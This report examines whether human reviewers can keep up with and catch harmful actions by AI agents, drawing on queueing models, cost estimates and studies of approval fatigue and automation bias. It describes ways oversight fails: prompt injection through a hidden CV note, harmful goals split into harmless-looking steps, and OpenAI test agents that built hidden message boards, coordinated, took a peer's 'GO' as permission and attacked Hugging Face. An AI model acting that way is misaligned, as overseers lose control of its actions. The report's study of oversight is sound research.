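Forecasts for banking assume many more agents per person. *Banking's agentic AI opportunity*, by the management consultancy McKinsey, includes a scenario with about 20 agents for each human. Banking Dive, a trade publication, describes a model in which one employee supervises 20 to 30. If a review takes 30 seconds and the employee spends 70% of her time reviewing, she can keep up with 20 agents only if each requests approval no more than about once every 14 minutes. If a review takes four minutes, the interval rises to nearly two hours. An agent that opens accounts or answers customers takes many actions in that time, so these forecasts make sense only if most actions go ahead without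 approval.

### Why waiting times climb

Requests arrive unevenly. When three come at once, two have to wait, and when none comes, the reviewer can't use the spare time to get ahead. A lightly loaded reviewer soon catches up after a burst, but one near full load has so few gaps that the backlog is often still there when the next burst arrives.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output. For one reviewer and requests that arrive at random, the average wait before a review begins is

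*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) ÷ 2 × *s*.

Here *ρ* is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that incoming requests take up, and *s* is again the average review time. The variability *c* is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their average. With 30-second reviews and *c* = 1, the waits are as follows:

| Load | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds |
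| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 99% | About 50 minutes |
| 100% or more | Grows without limit |

Between 50% and 99%, the reviewer does about twice as much work, and the agents wait 99 times as long.

Uneven review times make the waits longer. Suppose nine requests in ten take ten seconds to review and the tenth takes three and a half minutes. The average is still 30 seconds, but the waits are two and a half times those in the table, because each long review delays every request behind it. An organisation can shorten the waits by giving long reviews a separate queue and reviewer.

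In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an overloaded reviewer does best by checking fewer outputs and spending less time on each, because every extra minute delays all the other work. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers, but it suggests that time pressure would weaken review even if reviewers' attention never lapsed.

When an agent acts first and then refers the action to a person, waiting matters because the action may become harder to undo. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, compares the expected wait for review with the time during which the action can still be undone easily. If a bank can recall a payment only within five minutes and the average wait is nine and a half, the reviewer will usually see a bad payment too late to recall it.

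### What happened when developers doubled their output

The most detailed evidence from a real workplace comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025, the company set out to double its output with AI. It counted pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to shared code that colleagues can review before they take effect.

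By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total was 3.1 times as high, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each had doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by any colleague | 89% | 68% |
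| Reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a colleague without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful work and handled the rest quickly, though some approvals without comment may still follow a careful reading.

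Pull requests also took longer to get through review. Before output took off, one in ten of those that received written comments took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of review. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more pull requests bypassed review with written comments, not because reviewers worked faster.

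The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately busy with fixes after submitting AI-written work. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. A supporter of automated checks could fairly say that the company had been reviewing more than it needed to.

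A pull request usually bundles many of an agent's actions, so the company required far fewer than one approval per action, and its reviewers still fell behind. The company was unusual in having no limit on AI spending and a public target, so output may grow more slowly elsewhere.

Public code shows a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", a group with stronger signs of automation. That group's rate was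 only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so some of the difference predates the agents.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this kind of failure "oversight saturation". Agents produce more activity than reviewers can attend to, which leads to automation bias and approval fatigue. The report warns that saturation can set in long before anything visibly goes wrong. The software company officially measured success by the number of completed pull requests, which rose while human review of them became less thorough.

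### What the reviewing costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight accounts for 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, account for 20–25%. The estimate is McKinsey's own and excludes fixed costs such as computing infrastructure. The split differs for other work, and McKinsey notes that coding agents use far more tokens.

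The bank may be paying people to check only some of the agent's work. For an agent that signs up new customers, McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review only 10–20% of runs. If the customer-service estimate assumes a similar rate, reviewing every run would multiply the cost of oversight by five to ten and the total variable cost by roughly four to eight. A run may also contain many actions, and approving each one could cost even more.

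At $60 an hour, a 30-second human review costs 50 cents. At the mid-2026 price McKinsey quotes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the same amount would pay for the model to read 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. If models get cheaper while wages don't, human review will make up a growing share of the total cost.

Expensive oversight can be worth paying for. In McKinsey's example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents, and the total cost per customer falls from $50–150 to $10–30. The saving depends on people reviewing only a fraction of the work.

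### Ways to lighten the load

Hiring more reviewers shortens waits considerably if they share a queue, even when each stays just as busy. A lone reviewer who is busy 96% of the time keeps the average request waiting more than twelve minutes. According to the standard formula that *SARC* uses for shared queues, 26 equally busy reviewers cut the average wait to about 23 seconds, because one of them is likely to finish soon. This works only if any of the 26 can judge any request. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the limit is often a few senior reviewers or specialists, and requests that need them will wait more like those sent to the lone reviewer.

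Hiring reviewers may also cancel out the labour the agent saves. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking its output and correcting the errors that slip through take less human time than doing the work by hand. For example, if a clerk can enter an invoice in 20 seconds, taking 30 seconds to approve an agent's entry saves no time.

Batching helps when related requests share a context. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 of the 30 seconds understanding the task and ten checking the action itself. Reviewing ten actions from the same task together then takes 120 seconds, or 12 seconds each, and the 50 agents need 15 reviewers instead of 36. But an agent proposing one action a minute has to collect requests for ten minutes before anyone looks at them, and it may not be able to collect them at all if the second action depends on the result of the first. Batching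 therefore suits a list of similar refunds better than a series of commands that depend on each other.

Better interfaces can shorten each review. Olsen and Goodrich recommend that designers who want one person to run many robots focus on reducing the effort each interaction takes. Cutting reviews from 30 seconds to 15 would halve the number of reviewers needed, as long as the time saved had been spent finding information rather than judging it.

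Developers already use AI to help them review code. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention. But 89% also checked whether comments posted by AI were valid, so the tools create some reviewing work too. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary when she approves a change in her own name is partly trusting an automated check.

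An agent can also work on something else while it waits. If the reviewer has time to spare, the agent then loses almost nothing to the delay. But the reviewer can still answer only 120 requests an hour, and the queue is no longer limited by the number of agents. If the five agents that each work for 120 seconds between requests stop while they wait, at most five requests can be outstanding. If they carry on with other tasks, they make 150 requests an hour, 30 more than the reviewer can answer. After eight hours, 240 requests are waiting, which is two hours' work. Some will be out of date by the time she reaches them, and the agents will have to propose those actions again.

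A cap on incoming requests puts a brake back. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a way for institutions to handle large volumes of AI output, describes the backlog with a simple rule:

next backlog = current backlog + new review work − capacity,

with a minimum of zero. If eight hours of work arrive each day and the reviewers can do seven, they are 20 hours behind after 20 working days. The proposal is to send reviewers only as much as they have time for, which protects the time they can give to each request. If the cap relies on estimates of how long reviews will take, it needs a margin for estimates that prove too low.

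The organisation still has to decide what to do with requests above the cap. Reid and colleagues suggest slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. *SARC* also allows an organisation to ban the type of action, refuse requests by default or narrow the rule for what goes to a person. Refusing by default ensures that nothing runs without approval but leaves some work unfinished. Narrowing the rule keeps work moving but lets more actions run without a person seeing them. The software company chose speed, and late in the study it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

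## Do human reviewers catch harmful actions?

Hiring reviewers and shortening queues gives people time to check what an agent proposes, but this only helps if they reject the harmful actions. In the largest direct test so far, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's experiment, published in August 2026, compared human reviewers with auto mode, the company's automated check. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one routine permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

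The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of these, 800 were commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
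| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that already uses the check would therefore gain little by adding a reviewer like these testers, who stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If people and software made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have stopped about 16, so those 116 commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's rate stayed the same. In the earlier cost example, where a review costs 50 cents and one action in 1,000 is harmful, that drop means a harmful action would have to cause about $10,000 of damage, rather than about $2,900, for review to pay for itself.

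Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it can't explain most of the misses, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Turan concedes that it is optimistic to simulate a reviewer who starts out perfect. The decline is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Unless the command appeared at a random point, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been people who click faster.

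Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own work at stake. A developer who could lose a week's code may read more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether a few careful people would catch nearly everything or everyone would catch about one in seven. The difference would matter to an employer choosing reviewers.

The announcement also doesn't give the share of harmless requests that testers refused. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all requests, and at that rate the testers would have refused about 32 of the dangerous commands even if they recognised no danger. Chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, so the main doubt is how closely the task resembles work that people care about.

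### What a 97% approval rate means

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use, according to Anthropic. Dr. Web's *Permission Fatigue* reports an earlier Anthropic figure of about 93%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click through by reflex.

Human reviewers may well catch harmful actions, but their approval rate alone doesn't prove it. Most requests are harmless, and a careful reviewer should approve those. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, which is more than Claude Code's users do. Two reviewers who each refuse 30 requests in 1,000 have the same approval rate, even if one stopped the harmful action and the other refused only harmless ones. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, so an experiment that plants harmful commands is more informative than a log of approvals and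 refusals.

Users reject 39% of plans, as noted earlier. They may reject plans more often than single requests partly because a plan can be safe and still not be what they wanted. Single requests also give users little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only "Allow this action?".

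The 97% figure covers only the requests that users were shown. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which stopped some requests from appearing.

The comparison of flagged sessions described earlier didn't use an artificial task. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested was more than twice as common with manual approval as in auto mode, and Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested. But users chose their own mode, and some who chose manual approval had written rules that let commands run without it, so a person may never have seen some of the harmful actions. The comparison is therefore better evidence about manual mode as people use it than about careful review.

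### What independent researchers have found

People do much better when they know what to look for. Scale X's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed one threat in three, while Anthropic's testers missed more than five in six. But the game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous, far more than anyone would see at work.

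Some players caught threats by refusing almost everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Players blocked a harmless command that deletes old build files 45% of the time. They most often missed a command to run a script with a familiar name, approving it 65% of the time even though a log just above the request showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Scale X says the game is not an academic study, and its players chose to take part. The game still suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they expect one.

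In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested people who had more time. They gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faults passed the tests supplied with the task, though the researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 faults that passed the tests, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. An organisation therefore can't find its bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they are.

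In that study, beginners resolved 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a company should choose reviewers who know the work and not assume that frequent use of agents has taught them to supervise one.

People also rarely notice when an attacker has taken control of their agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks with hijacked agents, including one that screened job applicants and obeyed a note hidden in a CV. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, 14.1% answered "yes" or "unsure", and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Participants rated a medical task as the most dangerous, but they did not check it more effectively, and only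 7.3% noticed a problem.

Some evidence favours human supervision. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied 22 people on websites designed to manipulate them, for example with preselected options. Each person did some tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing others. When supervising, they avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often, four equally often and two less often, according to the paper's table of results (14 improved, according to its text). For preselected options, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

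Participants in that study almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, and they often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. They did better than the paid testers, perhaps because requests were rarer. But the study compared people supervising the agent with people working alone, not with the agent working alone, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the people. Participants also noticed fewer of the tricks while supervising, because they looked mainly at whatever the agent had selected.

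The form of supervision can matter more than the amount. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 people on live websites. The agent took problematic actions less often when people supervised it through plans. Plans did not help people correct such actions to the same extent once they were visible, so much of the benefit came from having fewer of them to catch.

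Reviewers sometimes stop a serious attack. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the change. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) reports that a human reviewer caught the attempt. One success can't establish a catch rate. Still, people who review code for a project usually know it and care about it, which Anthropic's testers had no reason to do.

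### Why attentive people miss things

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps. They had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step, which was easy to see. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

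Harmful actions are also rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. People who seldom find anything come to expect nothing and stop looking sooner. This may partly explain why players of the Scale X game did much better than Anthropic's testers, who were each shown one dangerous command in a whole session.

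As agents get safer, reviewers may get worse at catching the harm that remains. Screening actions with an automated check before they reach the reviewer makes this problem worse. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the check stops 89% of harmful actions and very few harmless ones. Only about one in 9,000 of the actions that reach the reviewer is then harmful, so she could approve requests for months without seeing a harmful one.

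Automation bias also makes harmful actions harder for reviewers to catch. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that usually alerted them to problems. When the computer failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave wrong advice, most followed it, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

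An approval request encourages the same error, because the agent has already chosen the action and the reviewer only has to agree. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to accept an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. Requests can also be worded to win approval, and reviewers tend to accept an agent's explanation of its work, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026).

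Hospitals have decades of experience with software that interrupts skilled people to have them confirm a decision. For example, it may warn a doctor who is prescribing a drug about an allergy or a dangerous combination. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received during the same patient visit.

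Overriding an alert isn't always a mistake, and neither is approving a request. In a study of outpatient alerts by Nanji and colleagues (2014), doctors overrode about half the alerts, and about half of those overrides were judged appropriate. Medical alerts appear because the software has found a possible problem, whereas many permission requests appear only because the agent is trying to run a command. These requests therefore give the reviewer even less reason to suspect that a particular one is harmful.

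Some failures have little to do with reviewers' attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

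### Planting test cases

Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and immediately tell the screeners whether they caught them. An approval gate could test reviewers the same way by inserting harmful requests, as long as it discards those requests even when a reviewer approves them. Anthropic's experiment worked much like this.

The tests would measure the catch rate and also make harmful requests less rare. If a reviewer handles 1,000 real requests, one of them harmful, planting 20 more harmful ones raises the harmful share from 0.1% to about 2% and adds 2% to her work. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate of her catch rate. If she catches 16, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. But a reviewer as poor as Anthropic's testers would catch about three, so the tests would soon distinguish the two.

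Short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback also helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007). With coding agents, the effect may fade quickly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task just before had contained an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, and seeing an obvious failure made no difference overall. If the pattern is real, though, an annual training day won't do much, and the tests have to recur throughout the work.

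Participants in that study also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may account for some of the gain. In Li and colleagues' study, over 90% of the people who recognised a risk said they would be more cautious in future. That is weak evidence, since programmers who missed faults were confident too.

The planted requests have to resemble real dangers. If they are all obvious deletions, reviewers will learn to spot deletions and may still approve a payment to the wrong account.

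### Rotation and fewer requests

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. At 30 seconds per request, a reviewer answers 50 requests in 25 minutes, so on a similar schedule she would rest at about the point where Anthropic's testers did worst.

But rotation can only keep reviewers as good as they were at the start. If Anthropic's testers had stayed fresh throughout, they would still have caught only about 17%. The schedule would also double the staff needed for the 50 agents in the earlier example, from 36 people to 72, which is expensive unless reviewers have other useful work between turns.

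An organisation can also reduce reviewers' fatigue by asking them for approval less often. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated several policies for deciding when to ask, under an assumed rate of fatigue, and found that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are the important ones. If a company drops the wrong requests, the reviewer never sees the harmful action.

### Making people slow down

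A gate can keep the "approve" button inactive for ten seconds, but there is little evidence that this would help. In the coding study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But fixing a fault takes time, so they may have spent longer because they noticed the fault, rather than noticing it because they spent longer. Reviewers can also look at something else during the delay.

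It's probably better to require a small task that the reviewer can't complete without reading. A treasurer approving a payment, for example, could have to type the last four digits of the account number from the original invoice, which would expose a changed account. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's advice. The designs reduced over-reliance, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction may therefore choose a poor one.

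Either measure is practical only for selected requests. Spending ten extra seconds on each of 3,000 requests an hour adds more than eight hours of work and requires about 12 more reviewers. Spending the extra time on only the riskiest 150 adds 25 minutes of work.

Warnings that interrupt people seem to work better than notices they can ignore, though most participants in the study by Li and colleagues noticed nothing wrong with either kind. The share who noticed something was 8.6% with a single notice at the start, 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that stopped their work. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact differences are uncertain. The alert appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so the system had to detect the problem before the person did.

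Clearer displays may save time without improving decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record an agent shows of its work to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study was small, but its results are a reason to measure catch rates before and after a redesign instead of asking users whether they like it.

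### Adding a second reviewer

If two people review each request independently and either can refuse it, both have to miss a harmful action before it gets through. With reviewers who each catch 13.6%, the combined catch rate is

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 0.25.

Two reviewers together would catch about 25% of harmful actions, at twice the cost of one. Matching the automated check would take about fifteen. Adding reviewers also increases wrong refusals. If each reviewer refuses 3% of harmless requests, two together would refuse nearly 6%.

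Even 25% is optimistic, because it assumes the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If the same commands fool everyone, the rate stays at 13.6% with a second reviewer. A reviewer who knows a colleague will also look, or has already approved, may check less carefully too. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight. The crews were as likely as the people working alone to miss problems the computer hadn't reported and to follow its wrong advice.

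An organisation that wants two reviewers should therefore hide each one's decision from the other, and preferably give them different information or choose people with different expertise. A check that works differently from a person can reduce misses much more than a second person can. In Anthropic's experiment, a second independent tester would have cut the misses from 910 to about 786, whereas the automated check cut them to 110.

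## Can a reviewer judge one step of a longer plan?

Fatigue and haste explain some harmful approvals, but a rested, careful reviewer can also approve a harmful step if nothing on her screen distinguishes it from a harmless one. Anthropic's testers could spot the planted command because it was clearly dangerous, but some harmful plans contain no single command that is clearly dangerous.

### Five acceptable steps

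Suppose a company hires a consultant to review its staff costs. The finance director asks an agent to send the consultant each department's total, and adds that no individual salaries may leave the company. The agent picks the wrong file, either by mistake or because someone planted an instruction in a document it read. It then asks for approval five times:

| Request | Why it looks acceptable | What the reviewer would need to see |
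|---|---|---|
| Copy staff_costs.xlsx to the project folder | Agents often work on copies | The file lists every employee's salary, and only the personnel department can open the original |
| Let anyone with the link view the project folder | The consultant has no company account | The folder now contains the salary file |
| Create a link to the folder | A link changes nothing in the folder | What a stranger could read by opening it |
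| Email the link to the consultant | He is the right recipient and expects a message | What the link opens, and the director's rule about salaries |
| Delete the folder's access log | The agent seems to be tidying up | The log is the only record of who opened the folder |

In other circumstances, the reviewer would be right to approve any of these steps, and refusing all copies and links would stop ordinary office work. The information she needs also changes from step to step. At the first step, she could object only if she knew that the agent would later open the folder to outsiders. At the fourth, she has to remember the first. By the fifth, the salaries have already been exposed, and approving the request destroys the record of who has read them.

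*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* calls a violation "local" if a reviewer can recognise it from the request alone, and "cumulative" if the reviewer must also relate the request to earlier steps. Attackers can exploit this difference by splitting a harmful goal into subtasks that look harmless. *AgentHazard* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate computers, includes such attacks.

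This kind of harm can happen without an attacker. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that what went wrong with Anthropic's vending machine can't be traced to a single faulty output. A manager who approved Claude's discounts one at a time might have found most of them reasonable.

Some measures that help reviewers keep up also make cumulative harm harder to see. If each request goes to a random member of a team of 26 reviewers, the five steps reach five different people about two-thirds of the time. A single reviewer who serves five agents in turn sees all five steps, but she answers about 16 requests from the other agents between the first and the last. An organisation can send every request from one task to the same person, but requests then wait longer when that person is busy.

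### What the reviewer has to know

To judge the email in the example, the reviewer has to know the goal (totals only), the current state (who can open the folder), the earlier actions (the copy and the change of permission) and the likely effect (a stranger can read the salaries). Mitchell and colleagues give a similar list and add that she must follow the agent's plan and know the task well enough to foresee what could go wrong. They argue that current interfaces don't help her keep all this in mind. She may have no way to find out some things, such as why the agent chose one tool over another or changed its plan.

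Even the goal can be uncertain. In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company work with a web-browsing agent. The participants' idea of a correct result often changed as the agent worked, so they had no fixed standard for judging its steps.

Reviewers also need to know what the agent has left out. One task in that study was to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. Five of the ten completed attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section. An approval gate would not have helped, because it only holds actions the agent proposes, not ones it skips. On another task, calculating what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, participants working with the agent got ten of twelve attempts wrong.

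The best direct evidence on how much the right information helps comes from an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers divided them equally among four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
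| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People with the full log approved far fewer unsafe requests than people with a short description, but they still approved about a third, even though they had all the facts. They did worse on cumulative violations, approving 29 of 80, than on local ones, approving 10 of 40.

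The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers did not preregister their analysis. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than people doing ordinary office work.

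The better screens also slowed reviewers down. The typical decision took twice as long with the last screen as with the short description, so a company that adopted the last screen might need about twice as many reviewers.

### How experienced developers manage

Mitchell and colleagues draw on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* for evidence of what people actually do. For that paper, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Passi is an author of both papers. Thirteen of the developers had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered what the developer did before, during and after an agent's work.

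The developers supervised agents mainly by setting limits and standing instructions beforehand, planning the work with the agent, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent run. Most never looked at its reasoning while it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had already divided the work into small tasks that agents finished quickly and people could test separately.

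When reviewing the result, many developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One objected to anything they disliked in the plan and ignored the rest, saying "I don't care what it does in between." Checking a plan is much quicker than checking the code, but it works only if the agent follows the plan, and Liu and colleagues found that agents don't always do so. In the salary example, the plan might have read "share the cost totals with the consultant", which is what the director wanted but not what the agent did.

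The developers also took shortcuts by treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming for anything odd, and trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This developer had read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations, because nobody has time to follow everything an agent does. That is a fair defence of the developers, but experts with good tools had still largely stopped judging single steps. There were exceptions, including one developer who read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

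Interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The sample was also narrow, since 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had generous budgets for AI. People with longer tasks or less experience would probably find supervision harder.

### The ironies of automation

Mitchell and colleagues connect these difficulties to *Ironies of automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. The irony is that the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose the skill and situational awareness they need to intervene. They get little practice on ordinary cases but must take over in the rare and difficult ones.

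An accountant who prepares cost summaries by hand knows that a file of department totals should have perhaps a dozen rows. If she sees one with 400, she'll suspect it lists individual people. After two years of approving summaries prepared by an agent, she may no longer notice the extra rows. Her successor, who has never prepared a summary, may not know what to look for.

One developer in the interviews wanted to change a font size and first spent a long time working out the agent's code. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about losing their own understanding of the code, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connectivity between brain regions.

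None of these studies measured whether the same reviewers catch fewer errors after a year of working with agents. The interviews and the survey record what people noticed or feared, and brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence of how well people review payments. The better, indirect argument is that skilled people catch more errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with programmers, and people generally lose skills they don't use. It is unclear how quickly this happens to reviewers.

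People learned which search results to trust, and they may also learn to judge an agent's actions. The second task is harder to learn because, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. To improve, she would need to find out which of her approvals were mistakes, and at many companies nobody tells her.

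### When the plan belongs to many agents

The salary example had one agent, and a patient reviewer could have looked at its five steps together. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

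METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, reports that the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 weeks of full-time work. This estimate is optimistic because about 6,000 of the items were files.

Many of the messages were strings of abbreviations in capital letters, and METR found them hard to interpret without a lot of context. Reid and colleagues list this among the general risks of using many agents, whose messages to one another can gradually become too hard for people to follow.

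The agents also divided up the work. Some looked for passwords and other credentials, some for weaknesses, and some coordinated the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point taken on work that originated with it. A reviewer who understood everything one agent did could still have missed what the group was doing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. An approval gate must therefore accept decisions only from people it can identify, whatever the agent believes it has permission to do.

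A team at OpenAI saw an early part of the plan in late May, about six weeks before the attack, when it noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with a security problem in the package store on 5 July didn't know about the message board or what the communication meant. Their staff rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

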